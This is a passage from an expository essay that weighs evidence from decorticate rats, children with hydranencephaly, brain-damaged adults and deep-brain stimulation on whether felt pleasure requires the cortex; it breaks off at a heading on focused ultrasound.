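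Panksepp puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Rewards are usually conscious in people, but people have a cortex, so this cannot show that rewards would be conscious without one. Adding a step between responding to a reward and feeling it is also less arbitrary than he suggests, since vision seems to have a similar step between responding to something and seeing it. The thalamic rats show that the part of the brain that makes a result worth repeating does not have to be in the hemispheres. A defender of the cortical view has to say that this worth can steer an animal without being felt, and that the cortex adds the feeling in intact animals.

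If rats without a cortex have no experience, then experience seems to do very little for rats, because those without a cortex explore, play, mate and learn almost as well as those with one. *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* argues that either rats do not rely on conscious experience to guide their behaviour in the way people do, or consciousness depends on different mechanisms in rats and in people. It concludes that the experiments count against the view that mammals are generally conscious and other vertebrates are not. Michel holds a view similar to that one, but counts birds as conscious too. He can still attribute experience to rats because they have a cortex, but he can't cite most of their behaviour as evidence, since most of it continues without a cortex.

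The choice also limits how far the results can be generalized to people. Human adults usually enter a vegetative state after such a loss, whereas rats get up and eat after comparable surgery. Disruption of the brainstem, which Merker points to, may explain part of the difference. But Coppola suggests that a brain that develops with a cortex can come to depend on it, and if so, the human brain may depend on it more than the rat's does. In that case, the play of decorticate rats would be only weak evidence about the boy.

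The table compares the three operations by the behaviour that most plausibly bears on pleasure.

| What the animal has lost | Pleasure-related behaviour that survives | What disappears or changes |
|---|---|---|
| The cortex (decorticate) | Play of normal vigour, with normal soliciting of partners; mating; care of pups; many kinds of learning | About half of the pins in play; changes in play with age and partner; parts of mating and maternal care; probably some learning about places and contexts |
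| The cortex and basal ganglia (thalamic) | Learning to act for a current in the hypothalamus; climbing and examining objects | Accepting reactions to tastes; effective grooming |
| All working connections above the midbrain (decerebrate) | Normal reactions to tastes, which change with hunger; more licking for stronger sugar when both strengths come in one session | Nearly all spontaneous activity except grooming; learning to avoid a taste that came before illness; comparison of sugars from one day to the next |

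## Children born without cerebral hemispheres

A rat that loses its cortex soon after birth still plays, mates and learns, but a human brain may depend on its cortex more than a rat's does. Children with hydranencephaly offer the nearest thing to a direct test of this. Unlike the rats' surgical lesions, their brain damage comes from a disrupted blood supply and varies from child to child, so comparing them with the rats has to begin with the anatomy.

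### What is lost and what is spared

When a blockage of the internal carotid arteries destroys most of the hemispheres, a separate set of arteries at the back of the brain still supplies the brainstem, cerebellum and most of the thalamus. *Hydranencephaly in Neonate With Prenatal Exposure to Alcohol During Pregnancy* describes how R. E. Myers produced the condition in monkeys. He tied off the carotid arteries and jugular veins of fetuses, returned the fetuses to the womb and examined their brains after birth. The earlier he blocked the vessels, the worse the loss.

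The amount of cortex that survives varies. Cecchetto, Milanese and colleagues (2013), in *Looking at the missing brain*, gathered 76 patients from earlier publications and added four of their own. Pavone and colleagues pass on the list of surviving areas for 22 cases. Part of the occipital lobe, the visual region at the back of the brain, survived in 19, part of the frontal lobe in 12, part of the temporal lobe at the side in six, and part of the parietal lobe in two. The list does not mention the insula, where Craig placed bodily feeling. Cecchetto and colleagues think the pattern of remnants follows the way the brain's arteries develop.

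The basal ganglia matter because decorticate rats keep theirs, and some of what those rats can do depends on them. Medical references disagree about whether children with hydranencephaly keep theirs. StatPearls, an online reference for clinicians, lists the basal ganglia among the parts that survive. Pavone and colleagues agree, and add that the striatum, the largest part of the basal ganglia, usually looks normal under the microscope. Applied Radiology says that only portions of the basal ganglia survive. eMedicine's *Hydranencephaly Imaging* describes the condition as a near-total or total absence of both the cortex and the basal ganglia. None of these references gives counts, so we cannot tell from them how often a child loses both. *A rare variation of hydranencephaly* describes a baby who had also lost the thalamus, and calls this a rare variant.

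The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Post‐ischemic disruptive sequences* (Fisher, Shannon and colleagues, 2026), a study of 46 fetuses that had suffered something like a stroke in the womb. Three had hydranencephaly, and in all three the damage affected nearly the whole cortex and the nuclei deep inside the hemispheres. All three also had damage on both sides of the tegmentum, the core of the brainstem, which contains much of the arousal network. Two of these pregnancies were terminated and the third fetus died in the womb, so their injuries were probably worse than those of children who live for years. But in five of the 46 fetuses, the researchers could see the brainstem damage only after applying special stains, so a brainstem that looks intact on a scan may still be damaged.

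A typical surviving child probably resembles a decorticate rat with some damage to the basal ganglia, while a minority resemble thalamic rats. Studies of the children's behaviour do not separate the two groups, which is a limitation because thalamic rats no longer show the accepting reactions to taste.

### Watching a few children closely

According to Andersson, the neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues Gregory Holmes and Paul Byrne were the first to document what these children can do at home. *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (1999) describes four children, aged 5 to 17, whom they examined there with their families present. The children could tell familiar people and places from unfamiliar ones, had musical preferences, and showed emotional reactions that suited the situation. Shewmon and colleagues judged all four to be conscious by the standards of an ordinary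 neurological examination.

A neurologist's examination is valuable evidence, but findings from four children can show only what is possible. Shewmon and colleagues did not present their patients as typical. They thought obvious signs of consciousness were relatively rare in children without a cortex, largely because the diagnosis leads people to expect nothing of the child.

To find out what was usual for these children, Merker joined an internet self-help group for their families in February 2003. He read more than 26,000 messages and saved about 1,200 that contained informative observations. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, who had arranged to take the children to Disney World in Florida, and filmed the children for four hours in all. They were between ten months and five years old, and Bower wrote in *Consciousness in the Raw* that roughly 80 percent of their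 brains was missing.

He saw children whose faces showed emotion. They smiled and laughed, and they fussed, cried or arched their backs when something displeased them. They responded differently to people they knew, and they preferred particular toys, tunes or videos. Some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise, or worked a switch that set off a favourite toy, with visible pleasure or excitement. A familiar adult could build up a game so that the child went from smiling to giggling to excited laughter, the closest the children come to the play of decorticate rats.

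Merker chose which messages to save, and he had a theory that predicted what he would find. Children are likely to get excited on a trip to Disney World, but it is hard to tell there what caused the excitement. His account is good evidence that some of the children do these things, but not of how many do.

### The caregiver survey

The survey that recorded the laughing boy ran from March 2006 to the end of May 2007. Barb Aleman, who founded the families' internet group, recruited 108 caregivers through two online forums used by about 200 families. Most of the 408 questions dealt with practical matters such as medicines and equipment. Aleman and Merker analysed the 106 that might have a bearing on whether the children are conscious. In 29 cases the child had died, so the caregiver answered from memory.

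| What caregivers said of the child | Number answering | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Feels pain | 92 | 96% |
| Can hear | 95 | 93% |
| Cries | 99 | 91% |
| Smiles | 95 | 89% |
| Recognises certain voices | 91 | 88% |
| Knows family members from strangers | 94 | 83% |
| Can call attention to himself or herself | 91 | 67% |
| Is ticklish | 93 | 56% |
| Shows signs of "wanting more" during play | 91 | 34% |
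| Gets more and more excited as a game builds up | 87 | 31% |
| Can see (without the answer "sometimes") | 91 | 31% |
| Can make choices | 89 | 27% |
| Reaches for objects | 90 | 26% |
| Has ever touched, rubbed or turned to a part that hurt | 90 | 9% |

The children react far more than they initiate. Aleman and Merker suggest that their movement disorders, which resemble severe cerebral palsy, may explain some of this, since a child who cannot control her arms will not reach for a toy even if she wants it. Calling out takes less motor control, and caregivers wrote 55 descriptions of when their child was most likely to call for attention. Thirty-one of these concerned company, such as "When you are playing with him and then stop". Eleven concerned bodily needs such as hunger or a wet nappy, and six mentioned both.

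The figure for games is lower than Merker's earlier account suggests. He wrote that a familiar adult can bring a child from smiles to laughter, but more than two thirds of the caregivers who answered said they could not. The five families in Florida may have had unusually responsive children, since parents who take a medically fragile child to Disney World have probably seen the child enjoy things before.

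One pair of questions asked caregivers of ticklish children to move the child's own hand against the child's body as they did when tickling. Of the 55 who answered, 62 percent reported no reaction, and of the 45 who answered a follow-up question, 78 percent said that the reaction was not the same as to ordinary tickling. Healthy people find it hard to tickle themselves because the brain predicts the touch its own movement will cause. The result here is hard to interpret because an adult was moving the hand, and a stiff hand pushed along the ribs may tickle less than an adult's fingers. Still, it suggests that the laughter depends on the kind of touch.

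When asked about the child's general mood, 58 of 98 caregivers chose "happy", 25 "quiet" and 13 "irritable", while two could not tell. Their written answers were more evenly balanced, with 199 mentions of smiling, 86 of laughing and 195 of crying. A caregiver who calls a child happy is summing up months or years of such moments, and the caregiver's hopes also affect that judgment.

### Whose children, and who judges them

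The caregivers were volunteers from a support group, which is a reason to doubt that the sample is representative, although Aleman and Merker see none. A family whose baby died within days has less reason to join, and a parent whose child never responds may have less to write about. Aleman and Merker's survival figures have the same problem, because they come from the group's own records. The figures cover 357 people born between 1979 and 2011, the oldest of whom was 33 at the time of the calculation, and about the same small fraction died in each age band. They conclude that people are wrong to believe that these children live only days or weeks. The children in the group did live longer, but Pavone and colleagues write that most affected children die before birth, and according to Scientific American most of those who are born die within a year.

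Long survival does not show that a patient is aware. McAbee, Chan and Erde reported in 2000 that people with hydranencephaly can live for up to 19 years, even when electrodes on the scalp detect no brain activity. In 2008, Bae and colleagues described an institutionalised woman with hydranencephaly. Aleman and Merker accept that she appeared to be in a vegetative state, but suggest that such people are unresponsive because they lack the constant loving attention that the children in the survey received. This could be true, but children with worse brain damage may also be harder for families to keep at home. Without scans and histories of both groups, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

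Aleman and Merker have a better reply to the charge that caregivers saw what they wanted to see. Parents would like to report that their child gives hugs or rubs a sore knee, and the questions made it easy to say yes. Yet 74 percent said their child does not give hugs or kisses, and 91 percent had never seen the child touch or turn to a part that hurt. The caregivers were evidently not inventing actions. However, it is easy to be honest about an action that requires working arms, and wishful thinking would be more likely to affect how a parent interprets a smile than whether they report one. The survey is therefore fairly reliable on what the children do, but the caregivers' most confident answer, that 96 percent of the children feel pain, is an interpretation of their crying.

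An experiment on vision provides a rough check on caregivers' reports. *Residual visual function after loss of both cerebral hemispheres in infancy* (2007) compares five children with 30 healthy infants between 5 and 12 months old. In such tests, an observer judges from the child's eye and head movements where an object has appeared. The five children did not respond to anything more than 5 degrees (about the width of three fingers held at arm's length) from the centre of their gaze, though two could still hold their gaze steady on something. These results agree well with the caregivers' reports, which mostly said that the child could not see or could see only sometimes, but less well with the 66 percent who said that the child turned his or her head towards or away from things in view.

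Another weakness is that nobody checked the brains of the children in the survey to confirm the diagnosis, and Pavone and colleagues note that doctors sometimes mistake severe hydrocephalus for hydranencephaly. Fourteen percent of caregivers said that their child used words meaningfully, and 15 percent that the child had a way to answer yes or no. Some of these children may have had a working cortex. A few wrong diagnoses could not produce an 88 percent figure for recognising voices, though, so misdiagnosis casts more doubt on the rare abilities than on the common ones. Aleman and Merker similarly treat an answer as typical of the condition only when at least three quarters of caregivers agreed on it.

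The evidence also comes from fewer independent sources than it seems to. Merker's messages, his five families, the survey and the survival figures all come from families who found each other online. Solms, who relies on these children to argue that feeling arises in the brainstem, quotes Merker's account of them at length. The only evidence of awareness from an independent group of researchers comes from Shewmon's four children, who were chosen for being responsive or happened to be so.

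### Whether the remaining cortex explains the behaviour

Most of the children have some cortex, and a defender of the cortical view can say that it produces whatever they experience. Merker replies that the children usually hear well and see badly, even though part of the visual cortex often survives and the auditory cortex hardly ever does. If the remaining cortex were responsible for these abilities, the children should see fairly well and hear badly. The parts of the brainstem that process sound are intact, whereas the optic nerve gets its blood from an artery that hydranencephaly usually affects.

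Caregivers say that the children recognise voices, and with so little auditory cortex left, this recognition almost certainly happens below the cortex. It also resolves the doubt about the laughing boy raised by the rats whose play no longer varied with their partner, since most of these children do distinguish between people, apparently by sound.

But the argument does not extend to feeling. Poor sight shows that little useful information reaches the remaining visual cortex, not what the other remnants are doing. Some frontal cortex survived in more than half of the 22 listed cases. Scans often show tissue left just above the eyes, and the areas there and along the midline are among those researchers most often link with pleasure. Someone could argue that the boy hears his mother through his brainstem and enjoys hearing her through a patch of frontal cortex.

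Merker also replies that remnants visible on a scan may have lost their connection to the thalamus, and that under the microscope they often prove to be scarred. Electrical recordings partly support him. Pavone and colleagues report that scalp recordings from these children are often flat or show only weak, slow waves. A working cortex would normally produce more activity than that, although scalp electrodes could miss a small patch on the underside of the brain. Together these points make it unlikely that remnants account for the smiling and laughing of most of the children, but they do not rule it out for any particular child. Nobody has published the scan, electrical recording and behaviour of each child in a large group.

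### Smiling with almost nothing above the midbrain

In 1926 the neurologist Eduard Gamper published a study of a girl he called a "midbrain being". He filmed her, and after her death he examined her brain under the microscope. She had no nerve tissue above the thalamus, and the thalamus itself did not work, so her behavior could not have come from spared cortex. Merker reports that she nevertheless smiled in the human way, which differs from the way apes smile. He concludes that the human brainstem contains the machinery for specifically human expressions.

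In the early 1970s, Jacob Steiner, working in Jerusalem, put sweet, sour and bitter solutions on the tongues of healthy newborns in their first hours, before they had been fed. Sweetness relaxed their faces and made them lick their lips and suck, sometimes with a hint of a smile. Bitterness made them open their mouths in disgust and try to spit. Steiner then tested some babies with anencephaly and hydranencephaly, and they made much the same faces.

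Merker treats Gamper's case as support for his theory, and he expects such a child to be conscious unless something else is wrong. But the case also supports his opponents' view. If a girl with nothing working above her midbrain can smile, the smile requires very little of the brain and looks more like a fixed reaction than a sign of joy. Steiner's babies had never been fed and had learned nothing about sweetness, so their expressions were innate. They closely resemble the decerebrate rats, which also make the right faces at sugar and bitter quinine. Patients in a vegetative state sometimes smile, cry or moan without any other sign of awareness.

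Andersson reports that critics have called the behaviour of the children with hydranencephaly "merely sophisticated reflexes". The description fits Steiner's babies, but it fits the older children less well if a reflex is a fixed response to a fixed stimulus. The boy laughs for his mother, smiles for his grandmother and searches for his teacher with his eyes. He must have learned who these people are, and his response depends on which of them is there. One caregiver described a child who takes a bottle only from familiar people, and another described a girl who screams when strangers touch her, or turns in on herself as if asleep. Of the 75 written answers about how children distinguish strangers from family, 60 percent described inhibition, avoidance or distress.

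The children do more than react by reflex, but their responses might still be unconscious. People can learn to respond to things without being conscious of them, and the children's brains might do the same with voices. Gualtiero Piccinini makes a similar reply to Merker, discussed in the next sections. In the blog discussion *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex*, a parent whose child lived for eleven and a half years answers with "lots of pictures and experiences". The observations so far cannot distinguish a learned reaction that is felt from one that is not.

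Merker thinks that apparent absence seizures are evidence that these children are conscious. Sixty percent of caregivers said that their child sometimes drifted into an absence, with a blank stare and no response, and one parent in an internet group described her daughter at such times as "off talking with the angels". Most of the caregivers who answered found it easy to tell when the child was back. Aleman and Merker argue that because the child was awake throughout, the child must be returning to consciousness. But the caregivers saw only that the child's responses stopped and started again, and on the cortical view a seizure could interrupt unfelt responses just as well. Aleman and Merker also acknowledge that no one has confirmed with brain recordings that these episodes are true absence seizures. The episodes do show that the children's ordinary waking state involves more than open eyes,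 because the children can lose responsiveness while still awake.

### Rewiring before birth

John Schlag's suggestion that a brain may reorganise itself after early damage applies especially to these children. Cecchetto and colleagues think the carotids usually close between the eighth and twelfth weeks of pregnancy, whereas many doctors assume this happens in the second trimester. At eight to twelve weeks, the fibres from the thalamus are only beginning to arrive beneath the future cortex. The brainstem of such a child develops from the start without the signals it would normally get from above.

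Studies of sight show that the age at which the brain is damaged matters. *Plasticity of the visual system after early* (2010) reports that the visual pathways outside the primary visual cortex expand more after early damage than after late damage. People with blindsight who were injured early also seem to have a stronger feeling that something is there in the blind part of their visual field. These people kept most of their cortex, and much of the expansion may have occurred there. But these findings fit the idea that a person whose brain is injured early can be conscious through pathways that would not be enough in someone injured as an adult.

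Shewmon and colleagues suggested that the abilities of their four children might reflect reorganisation in the brainstem and thalamus. Merker thinks no such special explanation is necessary, because his account of the midbrain predicts the children's behaviour and decorticate mammals already show it. His reply is weak here, because human adults who lose their cortex do not usually recover as rodents do.

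The rewiring objection, however, helps the cortical view less than it first appears to. If the laughing boy feels joy because his brainstem has taken on work that a healthy person's cortex does, then joy does not need a cortex. A defender could reply that a rewired brainstem counts as an "equivalent" of the cortex, as a bird's pallium does. That would preserve the wording of the cortical view but give up its main claim, because anything that turned out to feel could then be called equivalent. The objection does show that we can learn little from these children about where joy arises in a healthy adult's brain. It therefore bears on Merker's claim about the ordinary human brain, but not on his claim about the children.

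### The vegetative label

The 1994 task force put children born without cerebral hemispheres in the same category as adults who lose awareness after a brain injury. Its report, *Medical aspects of the persistent vegetative state*, lists severe congenital malformations of the nervous system as one of three kinds of disorder that can cause the state. Aleman and Merker say the report mentioned hydranencephaly without giving evidence or arguments. Merker thinks doctors were relying on the theory that the cortex is the organ of consciousness, which implies that children without one cannot be aware.

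Yet doctors define a vegetative state by behaviour. The criteria in *Persistent vegetative state* require, among other things, that a patient show no evidence of awareness of the surroundings, be unable to interact with others, and make no sustained, reproducible or purposeful response to sights, sounds, touch or pain. A child who regularly quietens for one voice and stiffens at another does not meet these criteria. If the caregivers are even roughly right about what they see, most of the children in the survey have been misdiagnosed. This is a weaker claim than saying they are conscious, and there is much better evidence for it.

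Doctors may also have had little chance to see these children respond. Many of the babies seem normal at first, but within the first year they usually develop stiffness and often seizures, have trouble keeping a steady temperature, and get food or fluid in their lungs. Hospitals see most of them during this period. Merker says the children tend to become stable once drugs, and sometimes a shunt, control these problems, and that families see them respond after that. A child who goes still or shuts down around strangers will also look less aware in a clinic than at home.

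The label affects treatment. Merker wrote in 2007 that parents who asked for pain relief for a child crying during an invasive procedure often met with surprise. He compared this with surgery on newborns a few decades earlier, which was often done with little anaesthesia. With more of the children surviving, at least some anaesthetists now plan for them as they would for others. *Unveiling what is absent within* discusses how to choose anaesthetics and keep the airway open for patients who need scans and palliative procedures. Surgeons remain unsure how much to do. Pavone and colleagues describe a three-year-old girl whose parents agreed to a shunt because her head was growing, but six months later she had not really improved. Doctors could make such decisions more easily and better if they knew whether a shunt relieves discomfort that the child feels.

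### The studies nobody has done

In 2014 Aleman and Merker pointed out that nobody had followed a group of these children over time and systematically recorded their behaviour. Nobody appears to have done so since. Later work consists mainly of case reports, reviews, ethical discussion and a study of fetuses by Fisher and colleagues. In *Neurophysiology, Neurophilosophy and their Ethical Dimension*, Martin proposed a special journal issue on consciousness in people with hydranencephaly. He works at a German clinic for people with severe intellectual disabilities, where a study of the kind Aleman and Merker described could be carried out.

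The evidence from these children resembles what Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025) call "cold cases" in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*. These are pieces of evidence that someone has offered for or against a theory of consciousness but that others have barely examined. Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues compare the buildup of these cases to a replication crisis, because nobody knows which would hold up, and recommend that independent researchers check them.

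A controlled test of children with hydranencephaly would not be difficult to begin, since the vision experiment already showed that they can take part in one. Researchers could visit the children at home and play recordings of the mother and a stranger saying the same words, in random order, while a camera records the child's face. People who do not know which voice was playing could then judge whether the child was smiling. Scans and electrical recordings of the same children would show whether those who smile at their mothers' voices are the ones with some remaining frontal cortex.

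## Brain damage and brain stimulation in adults

The laughing boy could not tell anyone what he feels, even in a perfect experiment with recorded voices. Illness or a stroke sometimes destroys the parts of an adult's cortex that neuroscientists most often link with feeling, and researchers can then ask the patient whether anything is missing from what they feel. But anyone able to answer has far more cortex than the boy, so these cases can show that a particular region is not needed for feeling, though they cannot show what someone with no cortex feels.

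### Patients without an insula

If Craig was right that the front of the insula is the basis of the feeling self, someone who has lost the insula on both sides should feel very little. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, examined such a patient, a survivor of herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that kills brain tissue, and found all aspects of feeling intact. They concluded that basic feelings arise below the cortex and that the cortex then repeats them, largely to connect them with decision-making and imagination.

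The case is strong evidence against Craig's theory but weaker evidence that feelings arise below the cortex. The researchers themselves say that the brainstem also sends information about the body to the somatosensory cortex, which registers touch, and to the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere. The patient's feelings might depend on either of these areas.

Another survivor of the same infection, known as Roger, fell ill in 1980 at age 28 and lost much of the cingulate cortex too. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) estimates that he is missing about 90 percent of the insula and 99 percent of the anterior cingulate, the front part of the cingulate cortex. He also lost the amygdala, the hippocampus and most of the medial prefrontal cortex. A small piece of the left insula remains,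 but its activity did not rise and fall with that of the regions it normally works with, so it probably does nothing. His brainstem, thalamus, hypothalamus and basal ganglia are largely intact, as is most of the cortex at the back of his brain. His intelligence is normal, but he forms almost no lasting new memories and cannot smell or taste.

Several theories place self-awareness in the regions Roger lost, so Philippi and colleagues tested him for it.

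| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| An experimenter secretly put black eye shadow on his nose and sat him at a mirror 15 minutes later | He noticed it, wiped it off and wondered aloud how it got there |
| 32 photographs, half of them including him | He made no mistakes on either of two days |
| The same pictures of him, cropped to show only the face | He recognised himself in 8 of 16, but never mistook anyone else for himself |
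| Moving a box on a screen with a mouse that only sometimes controlled it | He judged how much control he had about as well as healthy people did |
| Tickling, by himself and by an experimenter | He found the experimenter's touch more ticklish everywhere except the knees, which were not ticklish at all |
| A two-hour interview | He discussed consciousness, memory and death, and made jokes |

Most of these tests show that Roger can think about himself. The tickling test comes closest to measuring pleasure. He laughed in only three of the twelve trials, all when the experimenter tickled him. When the experimenter tickled his feet, he laughed out loud and his whole body jerked, but when Roger tickled them himself, he said, "Not as much." The caregiver survey included a similar test, in which adults were asked to move a child's hand, but Roger moved his own hand and could say how it felt. The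 next day he rated his left foot as more ticklish than his right, although touch on the left foot goes mainly to the right hemisphere, where his damage is worse. His family describes him as always happy, and happier than he was before the illness.

Roger's reports about himself need to be treated with caution, though. He insists that he can smell, but he could not identify a lemon under his nose while blindfolded. As soon as the blindfold came off, he said he could smell it. When the experimenter asked why he had failed before, he answered, "I guess sight makes things easier." Since he sincerely reports smelling things he cannot smell, he might also be mistaken when he reports feelings.

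### Roger's hand in ice water

Pain allows a better check, because researchers can compare what a person says with what the person does. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015), Roger put a hand into water at 33 °C and then into circulating water at 0 °C on four separate days. A curtain hid the tank, and nobody told him which water to expect. He rated his pain continuously on a ten-point scale, for strength in some trials and unpleasantness in others. A specialist scored his facial expressions from silent video without knowing which water he was touching.

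His rating reached the maximum in three of the four cold trials and 8.7 in the fourth. In warm water it stayed at or near zero. His face showed some pain for about a third of the time in the cold water and never in the warm, and his heart rate rose only in the cold. He also shouted, "I want it out!" If he had been inventing the pain, as he invented the smell of the lemon, his ratings, face and heart rate would probably not all have followed the temperature of water he could not see.

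Roger felt the cold more than most people do. On average he took his hand out of the cold water after 87 seconds, while 29 healthy men lasted 185 seconds. The comparison is rough because those men were 29 years old on average and Roger was 55. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the regions he lost normally suppress pain.

Pain has survived damage to the insula in other cases too. *Roles of the insular cortex in the modulation of pain* describes two people with extensive insular damage, on the left side only, who could still judge how painful something was. Feinstein and colleagues point out that these patients' somatosensory cortex responded far more strongly than usual. This is consistent with the cortical view, since another part of the cortex may have compensated for the loss.

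But damage to the cortex can change how much people mind pain. From the 1950s, surgeons treated chronic pain by destroying part of the anterior cingulate. Many patients still felt the pain but were less distressed by it, though most studies of the operation had poor controls. The two studies that measured responses to painful heat or cold after such an operation both found that pain ratings went up. Larger damage on both sides of the brain that includes the neighbouring supplementary motor area can leave people mute, motionless and apparently indifferent to pain. People whose strokes have damaged the right insula tend to get less pleasure from slow, gentle stroking.

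Roger still has his supplementary motor area, the primary somatosensory cortex on both sides, and the secondary somatosensory cortex on the left. Feinstein and colleagues name all of these as possible sources of his pain, along with the brainstem and thalamus. They scanned his brain while he was in pain to find out, but he moved too much for the scans to be usable.

His brain may also have reorganised itself in the decades after the illness. Feinstein and colleagues answer that if other regions can take over a function, the lost ones are not necessary for it. That is correct, but it doesn't show where pain arises in a healthy adult, and the cases of children with hydranencephaly don't show where joy arises in one either.

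Defenders of the subcortical view have sometimes claimed too much for these patients. *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* (Solms and Panksepp, 2012) quotes an interview with a man who had supposedly lost the whole insula on both sides. He is almost certainly Roger, since his answers, including a joke about a brain transplant, match Roger's almost word for word. The paper uses the case to argue that the cortical view is mistaken, but rightly concedes that it "disproves only Craig's restricted (insular) version" of that view. LeDoux and Brown, for example, attribute feeling to networks spread across the prefrontal, parietal and insular cortex, and Roger still has much of his prefrontal and parietal cortex.

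### When adults lose most of the cortex

No one who has lost the whole cortex has been able to describe the result. Adults who lose most of it on both sides usually end up in a vegetative state. This is the hardest fact to explain on the subcortical view, because if the brainstem is enough for felt pleasure, an adult whose brainstem survives such an injury should still laugh for his mother, as the boy does.

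Sal-Sarria and colleagues state that even severe damage confined to the cortex does not abolish wakefulness or emotional responsiveness, unless it also harms the upper brainstem, for example by pressing on it. The claim about wakefulness is uncontroversial, but the claim about emotion is hard to reconcile with Merker's acceptance that massive cortical damage typically leads to a vegetative state. Vegetative patients sometimes smile or cry, but not in any regular relation to what is happening around them.

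Merker replies that the brainstem works badly without its usual signals from the cortex. The connection is certainly large, since in cats about 17 visual areas of the cortex send fibres to the superior colliculus. His main evidence is the Sprague effect, the recovery of Sprague's cats after a second injury, to the midbrain. The colliculus on the side of the missing cortex had lost its cortical excitation, but the substantia nigra still inhibited it, partly through fibres that cross from the other side of the midbrain.

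Researchers have since produced a similar effect without permanent injury. Cooling part of the cortex on one side makes a cat neglect the opposite half of space, and also cooling the colliculus on the other side of the brain makes the neglect disappear. Merker also cites a person whose neglect of one side, caused by damage to the frontal cortex, improved after damage to the midbrain. The human case matters because people with neglect are often unaware of things on that side, and Merker thinks neglect may be the closest that damage to one part of the cortex comes to impairing consciousness.

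These findings support Merker's general point that a doctor who sees an ability disappear after cortical damage cannot assume that the cortex alone produced it. The cats are only a partial analogy for a vegetative adult, though. The Sprague effect depends on an imbalance between the two sides of the midbrain, and an adult who has lost the cortex on both sides may not have one. Losing excitation could still impair the brainstem, but the cat experiments do not show that the brainstem would recover if something replaced that excitation. The cats also recovered very little. The human patient may have regained awareness, but that person still had most of their cortex, which could have produced it.

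Rats are another problem for this explanation, because even adult rats recover after losing the cortex. Merker therefore has to suppose that the human brainstem relies more on the cortex than a rat's does. This is plausible, given how large the human cortex is, but it weakens his case. If an adult's brainstem cannot support feeling unless the cortex keeps it working, then an adult needs a cortex to feel. Merker could still be right that feeling happens in the brainstem, and the children, whose brainstems developed without a cortex, might still feel.

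A simpler explanation is that few adults lose only their cortex. The usual causes of such damage, lack of oxygen and severe head injury, can also damage the thalamus and other deep structures directly. That would make a vegetative adult a poor match for a decorticate rat, and neither side could learn much from comparing them. To test this, researchers would need to find adults with massive cortical damage but an intact thalamus and brainstem, and see whether they respond more than other vegetative patients.

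Doctors diagnose the vegetative state from behaviour, so some vegetative patients may feel something they cannot show. But patients who show no signs of feeling don't support the subcortical view, which still has to explain why children with hydranencephaly show so many.

### Damage to the brainstem itself

Damage to the brainstem's arousal system causes coma in people, as it did in Moruzzi and Magoun's animals. This effect is much clearer than the effects of cortical damage, but the reason for it is just as ambiguous. Moruzzi and Magoun's work also showed that sensory input alone does not wake the cortex, since cutting the cortex off from the core of the brainstem left it with slow, synchronised waves.

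Coma fits both views, because the injury stops both whatever the brainstem does by itself and its activation of the cortex. To distinguish the views, researchers would have to silence the brainstem while something else kept the cortex working normally, and then ask the person what they had felt, but nobody has done this.

Damage to the PAG looks more promising, because the PAG is not mainly an arousal structure. But the large injuries that abolish almost all purposeful behaviour probably also damage the arousal network around it. Sal-Sarria and colleagues equate the blank stare that can follow smaller injuries with "non-responsive wakefulness", another name for the vegetative state. If they are right, losing the PAG and losing the cortex can look much the same, so we can't tell from a patient's appearance which of them produces feeling.

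Damage to parts of the PAG has subtler effects. Sal-Sarria and colleagues link it to chronic pain, panic disorder and emotional blunting, in which people's emotions become weaker. If the PAG only kept the cortex active, damage to it should weaken all experience, not pain and emotion in particular. So the PAG seems to do more than that.

Even so, the periaqueductal gray (PAG) could affect pain and panic without being the place where they are felt. It sends signals to the spinal cord that weaken pain signals before they reach the brain, partly through the brain's own opioids. If this system fails, the cortex receives more pain signals than it should. The PAG also exchanges signals with the hypothalamus and amygdala, and receives them from the prefrontal cortex and insula.

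### Electrodes deep in the brain

Stimulation avoids one weakness of this evidence, because the patient is awake and can talk during it. In 1969 the neurosurgeon Blaine Nashold and his colleagues reported that stimulating the midbrain in and around the PAG could evoke strong emotions, including fear. In 1999 Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues described a woman with Parkinson's disease whose doctors were testing an electrode meant to treat it. When they passed current near the substantia nigra, she became profoundly sad within seconds, wept and said she no longer wanted to live. Her sadness lifted within about a minute and a half after they switched the current off.

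Nothing had happened to make her sad, and the speed of the change suggests that the current caused it fairly directly. According to Scientific American, defenders of the cortical view reply that the current could produce such feelings by setting off activity higher in the brain. Her case gives this reply some support, because a scan during stimulation showed increased activity in several areas, including the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. The scan cannot show whether that activity was the sadness, a result of it, or part of the thinking and speaking that went with it.

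The case strengthens Panksepp's argument from the fact that stimulating the cortex does not reliably evoke emotion, because a weak current in the right spot a few centimetres lower produced despair. If the emotion arises in the cortex, it is odd that stimulating the cortex indirectly works so much better than stimulating it directly. Still, the deep cell groups send fibres to large parts of the brain and may activate the cortex in a more natural pattern than an electrode on its surface can.

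Reports of pleasure are less convincing. From the 1950s, the American psychiatrist Robert Heath placed electrodes in the septal area, a region beneath the front of the cortex. Some of his patients described pleasant and often sexual feelings, and some repeatedly pressed a button to get the current. The pressing does not prove enjoyment, since a person can feel driven to do something without liking it. The patients' descriptions are better evidence, but most of these patients were severely ill, and they were describing an unfamiliar sensation to the doctor who had caused it. Heath's experiments were also poorly controlled, even by the standards of the time.

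All of these patients had a cortex, and they used it to describe what they felt. Their reports show that stimulating deep structures can change what someone feels. Thalamic rats have no cortex and cannot describe anything, but they still learn to act for a current in the hypothalamus, which shows that such stimulation can be rewarding without the hemispheres. Together, these results give a reasonable argument that the rats feel something, but only if the reward works the same way in rats and humans.

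### Focused ultrasound

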